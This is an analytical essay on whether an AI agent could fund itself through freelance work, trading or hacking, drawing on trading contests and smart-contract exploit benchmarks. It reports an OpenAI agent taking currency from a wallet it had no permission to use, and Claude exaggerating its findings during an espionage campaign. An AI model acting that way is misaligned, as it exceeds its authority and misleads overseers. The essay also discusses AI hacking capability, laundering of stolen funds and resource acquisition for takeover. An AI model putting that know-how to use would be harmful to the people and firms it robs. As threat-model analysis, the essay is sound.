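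The agent in Project Vend therefore never had to get a stranger's attention. It sold snacks and drinks, which customers could judge before paying, so nobody had to trust it to do good work later. Its success shows that an agent can keep a simple business going when demand already exists, but not whether the business breaks even, unless the accounts include the model's running costs. At Andon's full-sized shop in San Francisco, revenue over five months was about $20,000, and the AI alone cost roughly the same amount, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

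### Why customers were harder to find than work was to do

An agent gets faster and clearer feedback when it makes a product than when it looks for a buyer. It can run the software it writes, read the error message and try again a hundred times in an afternoon without anyone's permission. Potential customers may take days to answer an email, and most never do. The agent then can't tell whether the product, the price or the email was at fault.

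Models are now good enough at production work to set up a plausible business from a sentence or two of instructions. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about the parks and water projects that local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and added a marketing plan and proposed prices, all of which can be done before any customer has agreed to pay.

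Selling is also harder because email costs almost nothing to send. People receive far more offers than they want, and they rely on filters and their own suspicion to discard most of them. Making emails cheaper to write doesn't help much when the limit is how many people will read. Buyers look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a record of finished jobs or a recommendation from someone they know. A new agent has neither, and three days is too short to get either honestly.

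The Bottleneck trials made this worse by telling agents to make money immediately and giving them a three-day deadline, which left little reason to spend the first two days gaining people's trust. A longer trial might produce more patient behaviour, and some of the agents' mistakes, like sleeping for most of the trial, look fairly easy to fix. But an agent would still have to get past the bot checks and build a reputation.

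A freelance marketplace makes clients easier to find because they go there to hire someone. The agent would still have to compete for each job, and it would need an account, which requires bank access and identity checks that it couldn't pass without a sponsor.

### A worked example

Some rough arithmetic shows how far an agent might be from breaking even on freelance work. In the seven-model trial, Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models, and the agents spent another $360. Seven agents for three days makes 21 agent-days, so

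$3,160 ÷ 21 ≈ $150 per agent per day.

The true daily cost is a little higher because the company cut two of the runs short. An agent that worked steadily instead of sleeping would probably cost even more.

For revenue, the 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index were worth $143,991 in total, which is a mean of $600. (Mazeika and colleagues also state a mean of $632.60, which doesn't match their total.) With an acceptance rate of 16 percent, the expected revenue from each project is

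0.16 × $600 = $96, before costs.

An agent that costs $150 a day to run would need to complete about 1.6 such projects a day, or 11 a week, to break even. This is only a rough estimate, because the costs and the acceptance rate come from different models doing different things.

Under the index's budgets, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, $54 more than its expected revenue. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50, which equaled its expected revenue at an acceptance rate of 8.3 percent. The Center for AI Safety set these limits so that most projects would finish below them, so the real costs were lower, and the models appear to be fairly close to breaking even. If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time, it would need clients to accept 25 percent of its work to break even. The best score on the index rose by more than 13 percentage points in less than a year, and cheaper models would lower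 the acceptance rate needed.

The calculation assumes that the jobs simply arrive. To include the effort of winning them, let w be the share of bids that succeed and b the cost of making one bid. Let p be the chance that the client accepts the work, V the price and c the cost of doing the job. The expected profit from each bid is then

w(pV − c) − b.

Suppose the agent could do a $600 job for $50, with a 16 percent chance that the client would accept the work and pay for it. Its average profit would be $46 per job, before the cost of bidding. If it won one bid in 20, it would have to spend less than $2.30 on each bid to make a profit. If the expected payment for a job were less than the cost of doing it, winning more jobs would increase the agent's losses.

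The mean price may also overstate what the agent would earn. The median project on the index cost $200, so a few expensive projects pull the mean up. If the agent succeeds mainly on cheaper jobs, it will earn less than $96 on average. At the median price, a 16 percent acceptance rate gives an average of $32.

Reputation makes the freelance case harder. The formula treats each job as separate, but clients on a marketplace can see earlier clients' reviews. A freelancer whose work was rejected 84 percent of the time would soon have terrible reviews, and w would fall towards zero. An agent probably could not operate for long at an acceptance rate close to the one in this example, even if it covered its costs at first.

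An agent would do better to take only the jobs that suit it. Scale Labs found that the early successes on the index were mostly in a few kinds of work, including audio editing, logos, report writing and data retrieval. Success also depended little on how long a job took a human, so an agent might find some jobs that are tedious for people but easy for it. As a hypothetical example, if an agent spent $10 on each $100 job and only the satisfied half of its clients paid, it would make an average of $40 per job. No published trial has tested an agent that chooses its work this way, finds the clients and pays all its own costs.

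An AI agent looking for online work would compete with every human freelancer who uses the same model. According to Upwork (2026), the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production work on its marketplace grew by 90 percent in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13 percent. Some of that fall may come from clients ordering smaller jobs, but competition would also lower earnings, and the human freelancers already have accounts, reviews and regular clients.

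## Can an AI make money by trading?

A trader doesn't have to find customers, which was the problem that defeated the Bottleneck agents. An exchange matches each order with someone else's, and usually neither side learns who the other is. An agent with an account or wallet, some cash and a price feed can buy and sell within seconds. But unlike someone hiring a logo designer, the other party to a trade is often trying to make money from the same price.

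### Who pays the trader

Longmore (2026), in *Brave New Backtest*, argues that language models can't answer the critical question about a trading strategy, which is who pays you and why. There are roughly four answers:

- Better information. The trader knows something that the price doesn't yet reflect, and the people who sell too cheaply pay for not knowing it.
- Faster reaction. The trader acts on news before others have changed their orders.
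- Better forecasts. The trader has the same facts as everyone else but draws more accurate conclusions from them.
- Bearing risk. Shares tend to earn more than savings accounts because they can fall in value. Anyone with money can collect this payment by buying an index fund and waiting, so it rewards capital rather than skill.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why competition shrinks the first three without eliminating them. Suppose research costs c, and an informed trader earns an extra g(λ) when a share λ of traders do the research. As λ rises, their trades push more of the information into the price, so g(λ) falls. If prices reflected everything, nobody could recover the cost of research, and people would stop doing it. If nobody did it, prices would be badly wrong and research would pay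 very well. The market settles roughly where

g(λ) = c.

A trader for whom the research is barely worth doing only earns back its cost. A trader who can do the same research for less keeps the difference. An AI that reads every company filing for a few dollars might have this advantage, but only until other traders use the same AI.

### The Alpha Arena contests

The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known test with real money. In the first season of its Alpha Arena contest, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, it gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the method. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, standard indicators and the state of its account, and the model replied with an order. The models received no news. They traded perpetual futures, contracts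 that gain or lose value with the price of a coin, and could use leverage to take positions larger than their own money would buy.

Leverage can produce large gains or losses quickly. With about $10,300 in its account, the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a position in bitcoin worth about $67,000. Bitcoin rose 2.8 percent in 16 hours, and the agent made roughly $1,800, or 18 percent of its account.

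Leverage enlarged the losses too. Qwen3-Max gained 22 percent and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5 percent, but the other four models lost heavily. Published figures for the losses differ. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives Claude a final balance of $5,799, while Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports a loss of 31 percent, which would leave about $6,900. Both sets of figures show GPT-5 losing the most, around 60 percent, and the six accounts together losing between 28 and 30 percent.

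Besides supplying the cash, Nof1 arranged access to the exchange, chose the coins, calculated the indicators, built the program that placed the orders, and revised the prompt over many trial runs. In early runs, the agents traded so often that fees dominated the results, so Nof1 told them to plan their exits and make fewer, larger trades. According to Sina, Gemini 2.5 Pro still made 238 trades in the contest, compared with Qwen's 43.

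In a second contest, which began that November, eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks. A Bloomberg article in ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that each model had $10,000 in each of four two-week competitions with different rules. Together they lost about a third of the $320,000, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Nof1 announced that xAI's Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions and was up 12 percent on average (ForkLog, *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*). The other seven models therefore made money in only two of their 28 attempts.

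Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without elaborate software and data around them. He has an interest in saying this because his company plans to sell such software to amateur traders, but the results of its contests support his claim.

### How long a track record has to be

Grok's four wins could be luck. On 27 October 2025, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, but a week later they had lost most of their gains. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated a trader that placed random trades with similar leverage and about as often. In roughly 10 percent of the simulations, this trader made as much as the contest's leader had before those losses.

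Investors usually judge a track record by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. An investment that beats the safe rate by 10 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 10 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. After T years, the uncertainty in the measured average return is about the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average return by this uncertainty gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the result stands out from luck:

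t ≈ S × √T,

where S is the annual Sharpe ratio. Statisticians commonly look for a t of about 2. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be pleased to have, needs four years to reach it. To get there in a 17-day contest, a model would need a ratio of about 9.

Weaker strategies can take decades to show a statistically significant return. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites a test of one published agent design whose Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. At those ratios, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about 22 years of returns before costs, or 83 years of returns after costs.

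Contests also have many entrants, so one can do well by luck. If 32 results were independent and no model had any skill, the chance that at least one reached a t-statistic of 2 would still be slightly better than even. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracked 11 AI trading arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two arenas.

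Grok 4.20 may have had more than luck, but its four competitions covered the same two weeks and the same few stocks, so they are closer to one success than to four independent ones.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. Trading in these markets should suit language models better than trading on three-minute price data, because a model can read and reason about the news. Models have also become good at forecasting. In a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the pooled forecasts of a group of models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd in a forecasting tournament.

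An AI that does well in forecasting tournaments may still earn little by trading, because its profit depends on how far the market price is from the true probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader correctly thinks the chance is 90 percent. At a price of 60 cents, the trader's expected profit is 30 cents before fees. If other traders forecast nearly as well and the price is 89 cents, it is one cent.

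In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, for 57 days from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. For the last four weeks, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole market instead of choosing from 29 kinds of contract. They lost only 1.1 percent on average there.

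Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models made better choices on Polymarket or its prices were more favorable. The models also traded about a third as often on Polymarket, and one didn't trade at all. Trading less would help because it means paying the spread less often. The spread is the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell, and on these markets it is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has immediately lost 4 percent, and six such round trips with its whole account would cost more than a fifth of its money.

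Newer models traded simulated money for three days. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gained 6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10 percent, which is about the range that chance could produce in that time.

### Tests on past prices

Backtesting, which means running agents on historical prices, gives researchers longer records, but the model's training data may include what happened next. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the uncertainty range included zero.

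Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 75 papers that tested AI models on trading and found that half deducted no trading costs. An overlapping set of 51 papers might have tested models on periods covered by the models' training data, and 50 of these took no effective steps to prevent it.

Wang built a stricter backtest with 56 large American stocks and three periods: the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. The agents saw each headline only after it was published and paid realistic trading costs, and in some runs Wang hid the company names. A simple rule that traded on company announcements appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, as many studies do. When the rule had to wait for each headline to appear and trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.07 percent.

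Six models completed 91 runs, and none produced statistically significant alpha, the return beyond what the portfolio earned by holding the market and popular styles of stock. In the median run, the market and those styles accounted for 78 percent of the return. The models did no worse when Wang removed the headlines. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

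These were small and medium-sized models that traded once a week, so the result doesn't rule out that the strongest systems have an edge. Other tests give some reason to doubt that general ability carries over easily to trading. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tested models on live markets, found that their scores on ordinary tests were a poor guide to their trading results. In another live test, *When Agents Trade* (2025), the choice of model affected the results less than the design of the agent around it.

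### From $300 to $1 million

Suppose an agent does have an edge and starts with the $300 that Bottleneck Labs gave its agents. At a return of r per period, the number of periods it needs to reach $1 million is

ln(1,000,000 ÷ 300) ÷ ln(1 + r).

Reaching this target would take 20 years at 50 percent a year, which would be an exceptional return for a fund. At 5 percent a month, or about 80 percent a year, it would take nearly 14 years. To reach it in one year, the agent would have to almost double its money every month.

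The agent also has to pay for itself during that time. Even a model that costs a dollar an hour to run costs $8,760 a year, and an agent earning 50 percent a year would need about $17,500 of capital to cover that. With $300, its first year's profit would pay for about six days of running costs. So trading is a poor way to get started, but a good way to multiply money that an agent has earned, stolen or received from a sponsor. At the same 50 percent a year, $10,000 would grow to $1 million in a little over 11 years if somebody else paid the running costs.

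An AI that wanted money quickly could gamble and hope to get lucky, but it would be very unlikely to turn a small stake into a large sum. If bets are fair and the AI can't go into debt, its chance of turning $300 into $1 million is at most 3 in 10,000, whatever betting system it uses, and fees lower that chance. Running thousands of copies that each gamble doesn't help, because their combined stakes would be at least as large as the total they could expect to end up with.

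### How much money a strategy can hold

Large traders have a different problem. A big order uses up the best available offers and pushes the price against the person placing it. Traders estimate this market impact with a square-root rule:

impact ≈ σ × √(Q ÷ V),

where σ is the asset's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the value that normally changes hands in a day. Wang uses the same rule to charge his agents for large orders.

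Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2 percent and $100 million of daily trading, and an agent's forecasts are worth 0.5 percent per trade before impact, the price change caused by its own order. On a $10,000 order, the impact is 0.02 percent, which costs the agent $2 of an expected $50 gain. On a $1 million order, the impact is 0.2 percent, and the profit is about $3,000. Profit peaks at about $4,600, with an order of $2.8 million. At $6.25 million, the impact cancels the whole 0.5 percent, and any larger order loses money.

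The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, faced this limit. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. That is strong evidence that skilled computer trading can beat the market for decades. But Renaissance closed the fund to outside investors, and for years it held the fund at around $10 billion by paying out profits instead of reinvesting them. At 66 percent a year, $10 billion would grow to $1 trillion in just over nine years, so Renaissance would have had little reason to pay out the profits if its strategies could have absorbed them.

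Market impact would not stop an AI from making its first few million dollars, but it matters for the claim that trading could pay for many data centres.

### What a much better forecaster could do

Someone who expects an AI like Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's can reply that these traders were only slightly better than the market. The square-root rule partly supports this reply. If the value of the agent's forecast doubles, the most profitable order becomes four times as large and the maximum profit eight times as large. In the example above, doubling the edge from 0.5 to 1 percent would raise the maximum profit per trade from about $4,600 to $37,000. A very good forecaster could also trade in thousands of markets at once, and its returns would be steady enough to distinguish from luck within months.

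Intelligence doesn't remove every limit on forecasting. A price in six months depends partly on decisions nobody has made yet and data nobody has collected. Nobody knows how much of the unpredictability in markets comes from these limits and how much from a lack of skill, though Medallion's record suggests that ordinary investors were missing quite a lot.

The more serious difficulty is competition. If many people can rent the same forecaster, they will all buy the same underpriced shares, and the price will rise until little profit is left. In Wang's tests, the five models that traded more than a few times came from different companies, but all favoured the stocks with the most positive news. Cheap AI research also lowers c, the cost of information in the Grossman–Stiglitz argument, so more traders do research and each earns less from it. To make a fortune, an AI would have to stay ahead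 of its competitors for as long as its profits took to compound. A copy of a widely available model would have no such lead, though a developer's unreleased model might have one for a few months.

Public tests might miss an AI that had already succeeded. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, pointed out that anyone whose AI begins to make money will keep quiet about it. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* describes the results published so far as "indistinguishable from random". The failures in public contests are good evidence about simple agents with public data, but we can infer little from them about what well-funded firms can do in private.

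### What exchanges and regulators can see

American brokers and stock exchanges report orders to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators can use to trace an order to a broker's customer. Traders who buy and sell at least $20 million of listed stock in a day have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Exchanges look for patterns that suggest manipulation, such as placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. But the records don't show whether a person or a program made the decision, and automated trading is too common to be suspicious in itself.

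Anyone can look up a wallet's trades on Hyperliquid, so outsiders could check Nof1's results. But the trades don't show who or what placed them.

Legal trading is therefore probably harder to detect than the Bottleneck agents' emails and invoices. An agent that trades badly loses its own money, so strangers have no reason to complain. A successful agent would look like any other profitable customer until it became very large, broke the rules, or tried to withdraw its profits through a bank that asked who it was.

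## What could an AI gain by hacking?

Trading takes capital, and time for the profits to build up. Theft takes less of both, which is probably why the AI breaks into something early on in so many versions of the old argument.

A break-in can yield money, information that is worth money, or control of machines. To turn information into money, an AI needs a buyer, a victim who will pay to keep it private, or an account in which to trade on it. In 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission charged 32 people and companies over a scheme in which hackers stole press releases before publication, and traders with brokerage accounts used the releases to make more than $100 million. Control of a machine gives the AI somewhere to keep its files and perhaps processors to run on, but no money.

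### Robbing smart contracts in simulation

Smart contracts are the cleanest test of theft because exploiting a flaw in one can yield money directly. Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood on a past date, let an agent attack the copy, and count exactly what it would have taken. After a simulated break-in at an ordinary company, they would have to guess what the stolen files were worth. Smart contracts also pay out without human review, whereas a bank clerk can hold up a strange withdrawal. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because he considers a human process to be a security feature.

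Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the MATS research programme, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The AI agent got each contract's source code and an hour to write a working attack, and each model had eight tries at each contract. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money.

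Many of these thefts had been public for years, so the models might have remembered them from their training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between them robbed 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. The success rate was 56 percent, compared with 51 percent on the full set, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the success. The average theft was much smaller, at about $240,000 compared with $2.7 million on the full set. Two contracts held 92 percent of the total, and the other 17 averaged roughly $22,000 each.

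Besides the source code, the agents received details of the contract's balances, trading tools, and a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices. The currency may matter less than it seems, because real attackers can sometimes borrow the capital for an attack. A bigger advantage was that every contract on the benchmark had a flaw that someone had already found worth exploiting, whereas a real thief would have to find such contracts first.

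### Scanning contracts that nobody had robbed

Xiao and colleagues also ran an experiment without the list. They started with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept tokens that people were trading and that had public source code and at least $1,000 available to trade against. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each tried every contract once, again in simulation. Both found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476.

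This is a better guide to what an AI could expect to earn than the $550.1 million, because it includes the cost of all the contracts where the agent found nothing. Let q be the share of contracts the agent can rob, v the average haul and k the cost of trying one contract. The expected profit per contract is then

qv − k = (2 ÷ 2,849) × $1,847 − $1.22 ≈ $0.08.

GPT-5 would have made $218 from the whole scan. That would pay for about a day and a half of running an agent that cost $150 a day, like those in the Bottleneck trial. The agent would then have to wait for people to create more contracts, because the scan had already covered six months' worth on that blockchain.

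The profit also depended on reaching the contracts before anyone else. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one contract, an anonymous volunteer rescued it first. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the other, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. If anyone had reached either contract before the agent, the scan would have lost money. A private simulation also leaves out the competition on a live blockchain, where other people's programs watch for profitable transactions and try to complete them first.

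With only two successes, it is hard to estimate how often such a search would make a profit. A single contract holding $100,000 would have made the scan very profitable. Costs are also falling. Xiao and colleagues found that the computing needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. The same saving on GPT-5's search would have raised the profit to almost $2,700, provided nobody else's searches had become cheaper too.

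### Do the 2026 models do better?

AI models do much better at reproducing past thefts. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reran SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview robbed all 12 contracts, for $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Across Anthropic's releases since Opus 4.5, the total taken has doubled every 0.7 months, but that can't go on for long with these contracts because Mythos Preview has already robbed them all.

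Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the scan of unrobbed contracts, the more informative of the two experiments, so its results still come from 2025 models. The profit a 2026 model would make from such a search is unknown. It would probably find more flaws, but someone else using a 2026 model might already have exploited them.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that results depend heavily on how much help the agent gets. EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, uses flaws that human auditors found in competitions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting them, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models came out. The agent that did best at finding flaws found 65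 percent of them, but no agent completed a theft at a profit in 110 total attempts.

Agents failed every time in March, but one succeeded every time in May. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because weaker models also stole from some of the contracts in Cheng's test. The set-ups also differed: SCONE-bench gives an agent eight tries, background data and plenty of currency, while Peng and colleagues made their agents look up the state of the blockchain and assemble the tokens for the attack themselves. An AI on its own would start from conditions closer to Peng's.

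*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger set of 200 past thefts. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, captured on average 43.7 percent of what the real attacker had made, $57.4 million in all, for $2.39 per attempt. The agents had been told which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was. When they had to identify both themselves, the best score was 37.5 percent.

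### Breaking into company networks

Most of the world's money and information is not in smart contracts, so an AI thief might want to break into ordinary companies' networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

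In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10. AISI reported that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the agent started with access to them.

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its security is much stronger, and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2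 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78 percent, so GPT-6.2 Astra was very reliable on this network under these conditions. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse this kind of work. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff, human or AI, to react to an alarm. One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows more about what a model can do once it is inside a network than about whether it can get in.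 It shows almost nothing about whether the attack would be detected, because nobody was monitoring the network.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a similar caution from Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He said the results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

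The models in Zero Energy obtained an administrator's credentials but no money. To profit, a real attacker would have to extort the network's owner or find something on the network to sell. AI companies' own test agents broke into outside organizations in 2026, so there is little doubt that agents can get into some real systems. None of the ranges tests whether an agent could then make money from that access.

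### GTG-1002 and the people behind it

The best-documented campaign that used AI against real targets sought information for espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

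*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the large American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign to make decisions, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it and which data to take.

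The remaining 10 to 20 percent understates what the humans contributed. They had chosen the targets, built the software that directed the agents, obtained the accounts, and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, so they supplied nearly all of the starting endowment. They also checked the results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or claimed to have passwords that didn't work. And they had a customer, since a government that wants another government's documents will take them as they are. An AI working for itself would have to find a buyer for stolen files without getting caught, which seems a lot like the sales problem that the Bottleneck agents failed to solve.

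Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and closed the accounts over the following ten days while it worked out the scale. The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates from its logs, and some security researchers complained that it hadn't published enough technical evidence for outsiders to check its claims.

### What human criminals earn

Human hackers' earnings show how much money hacking can bring in. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, estimated that hackers stole about $2.2 billion in crypto in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. It estimated that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024 to get their files back or keep them private.

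The $4.6 million that the models took in the post-training part of SCONE-bench is about 0.14 percent of the 2025 total. Xiao and colleagues write that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025, but this covers only the kind of theft in their benchmark. They excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people, which include some of the largest.

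In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a crypto exchange, in the largest crypto theft on record. It accounted for more than 40 percent of all crypto stolen that year. The FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers had compromised a company whose software Bybit used to manage its wallets, and Bybit's staff then approved a transfer that looked routine. The theft therefore depended on people as well as code, and a government had spent years building the team that carried it out.

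Profits from crypto theft are also very uneven. In the 539 past thefts for which Huang and colleagues could calculate the attacker's profit, the mean was $2.1 million but the median was only $49,000. A new thief should expect a profit nearer the median, which doesn't count failed attempts.

Ransomware makes money only if victims agree to pay, and more of them now refuse. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs for victims, found that only about a quarter of its clients paid in the last three months of 2024, and the median payment was around $110,000. If an AI could really break into companies for $168 each, its computing costs would be tiny compared with a ransom of that size. It would still have to bargain with the victim, probably while the police and a professional negotiator listened, and then find a way to spend the ransom.

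### Why stealing is easier than spending

A theft from a smart contract can be over in seconds, and usually nobody can reverse it. Anyone can see that the money is gone, but usually too late to act, so the theft may still count as undetected.

Stolen cryptocurrency is hard to spend. Companies like Chainalysis label stolen coins and follow each transfer, so exchanges and stablecoin issuers know what to freeze. If the thief has stolen an obscure token, they also have to trade it for something more useful, and a large sale pushes down the price.

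According to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, investigators could still trace 88.9 percent of the stolen money a month after the theft, while 7.6 percent had "gone dark" and exchanges and other firms had frozen 3.5 percent. After two months, the traceable share had fallen to 68.6 percent and the dark share had risen to 27.6 percent, with only 3.8 percent frozen. Tracing most of the money did not lead to recovering much of it, and delay helped the thieves. But North Korea had experienced launderers and a state to protect them, which an AI might not have.

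In 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoins, then worth around $70 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. More than five years later, US investigators found the private keys to about 94,000 of them in a file in his online storage account and seized the coins, by then worth $3.6 billion. Although Lichtenstein was clever enough to rob a major exchange, and had a passport and his wife as an accomplice, he had left almost four-fifths of the bitcoins unspent.

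An exchange could refuse an AI's stolen coins, even though the AI couldn't go to prison. Small thefts would work best for an AI, because a theft of $2,500 wouldn't prompt an international investigation and the AI could spend that much directly with the few suppliers that accept crypto. Agents might not regard this as theft. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent ran short of test currency, which had no monetary value, and took some from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI found out three months later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

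Theft on that scale might pay an agent's bills for a while, but it wouldn't buy a data centre. For that, the AI would need to steal millions, and exchanges, tracing firms and the FBI respond to thefts of that size.

### Does AI-assisted defence close the opening?

Defenders can use the same models, and in some ways their job is easier. Before publishing a smart contract, a developer can pay a dollar or two to have an agent attack it, while a thief has to search thousands of contracts to find a vulnerable one. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how organizations can use AI to strengthen their systems, spot intruders and respond automatically.

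Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations disclosed, and found 262 percent more in May 2026 than the 2025 level. Part of that increase may come from a burst of spending rather than a better model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and very heavily checked software. That is encouraging for defence, since earlier tools, including AI ones, seem to have found most of curl's flaws already.

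Finding a flaw helps only if someone then fixes it. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5's repairs blocked the attack in 48 percent of cases, but about half of those repairs also broke legitimate transactions, which left a score of 23.4 percent. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 99 percent of the attacks but kept the contract working in only 1 percent of cases.

*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* points out that many published smart contracts can't be repaired, because their code is permanent by design and their owners may be anonymous, with no channel for reporting flaws.

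The same 2026 paper adds that attackers can run their own models and tools, so a contract's owner can't count on an AI company's safeguards to stop them. Xiao and colleagues ran into the reporting problem with both of the flaws their agents found. One developer never replied, and they couldn't find a way to contact the other. Even if a scan of a permanent contract finds no flaws today, next year's model might still find one, and by then the owner may be unable to change the code.

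Company networks are easier to fix, but not every company will fix theirs. Haigh wants organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, which many have never managed. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider threats. An AI without human allies would be at a disadvantage in those areas.

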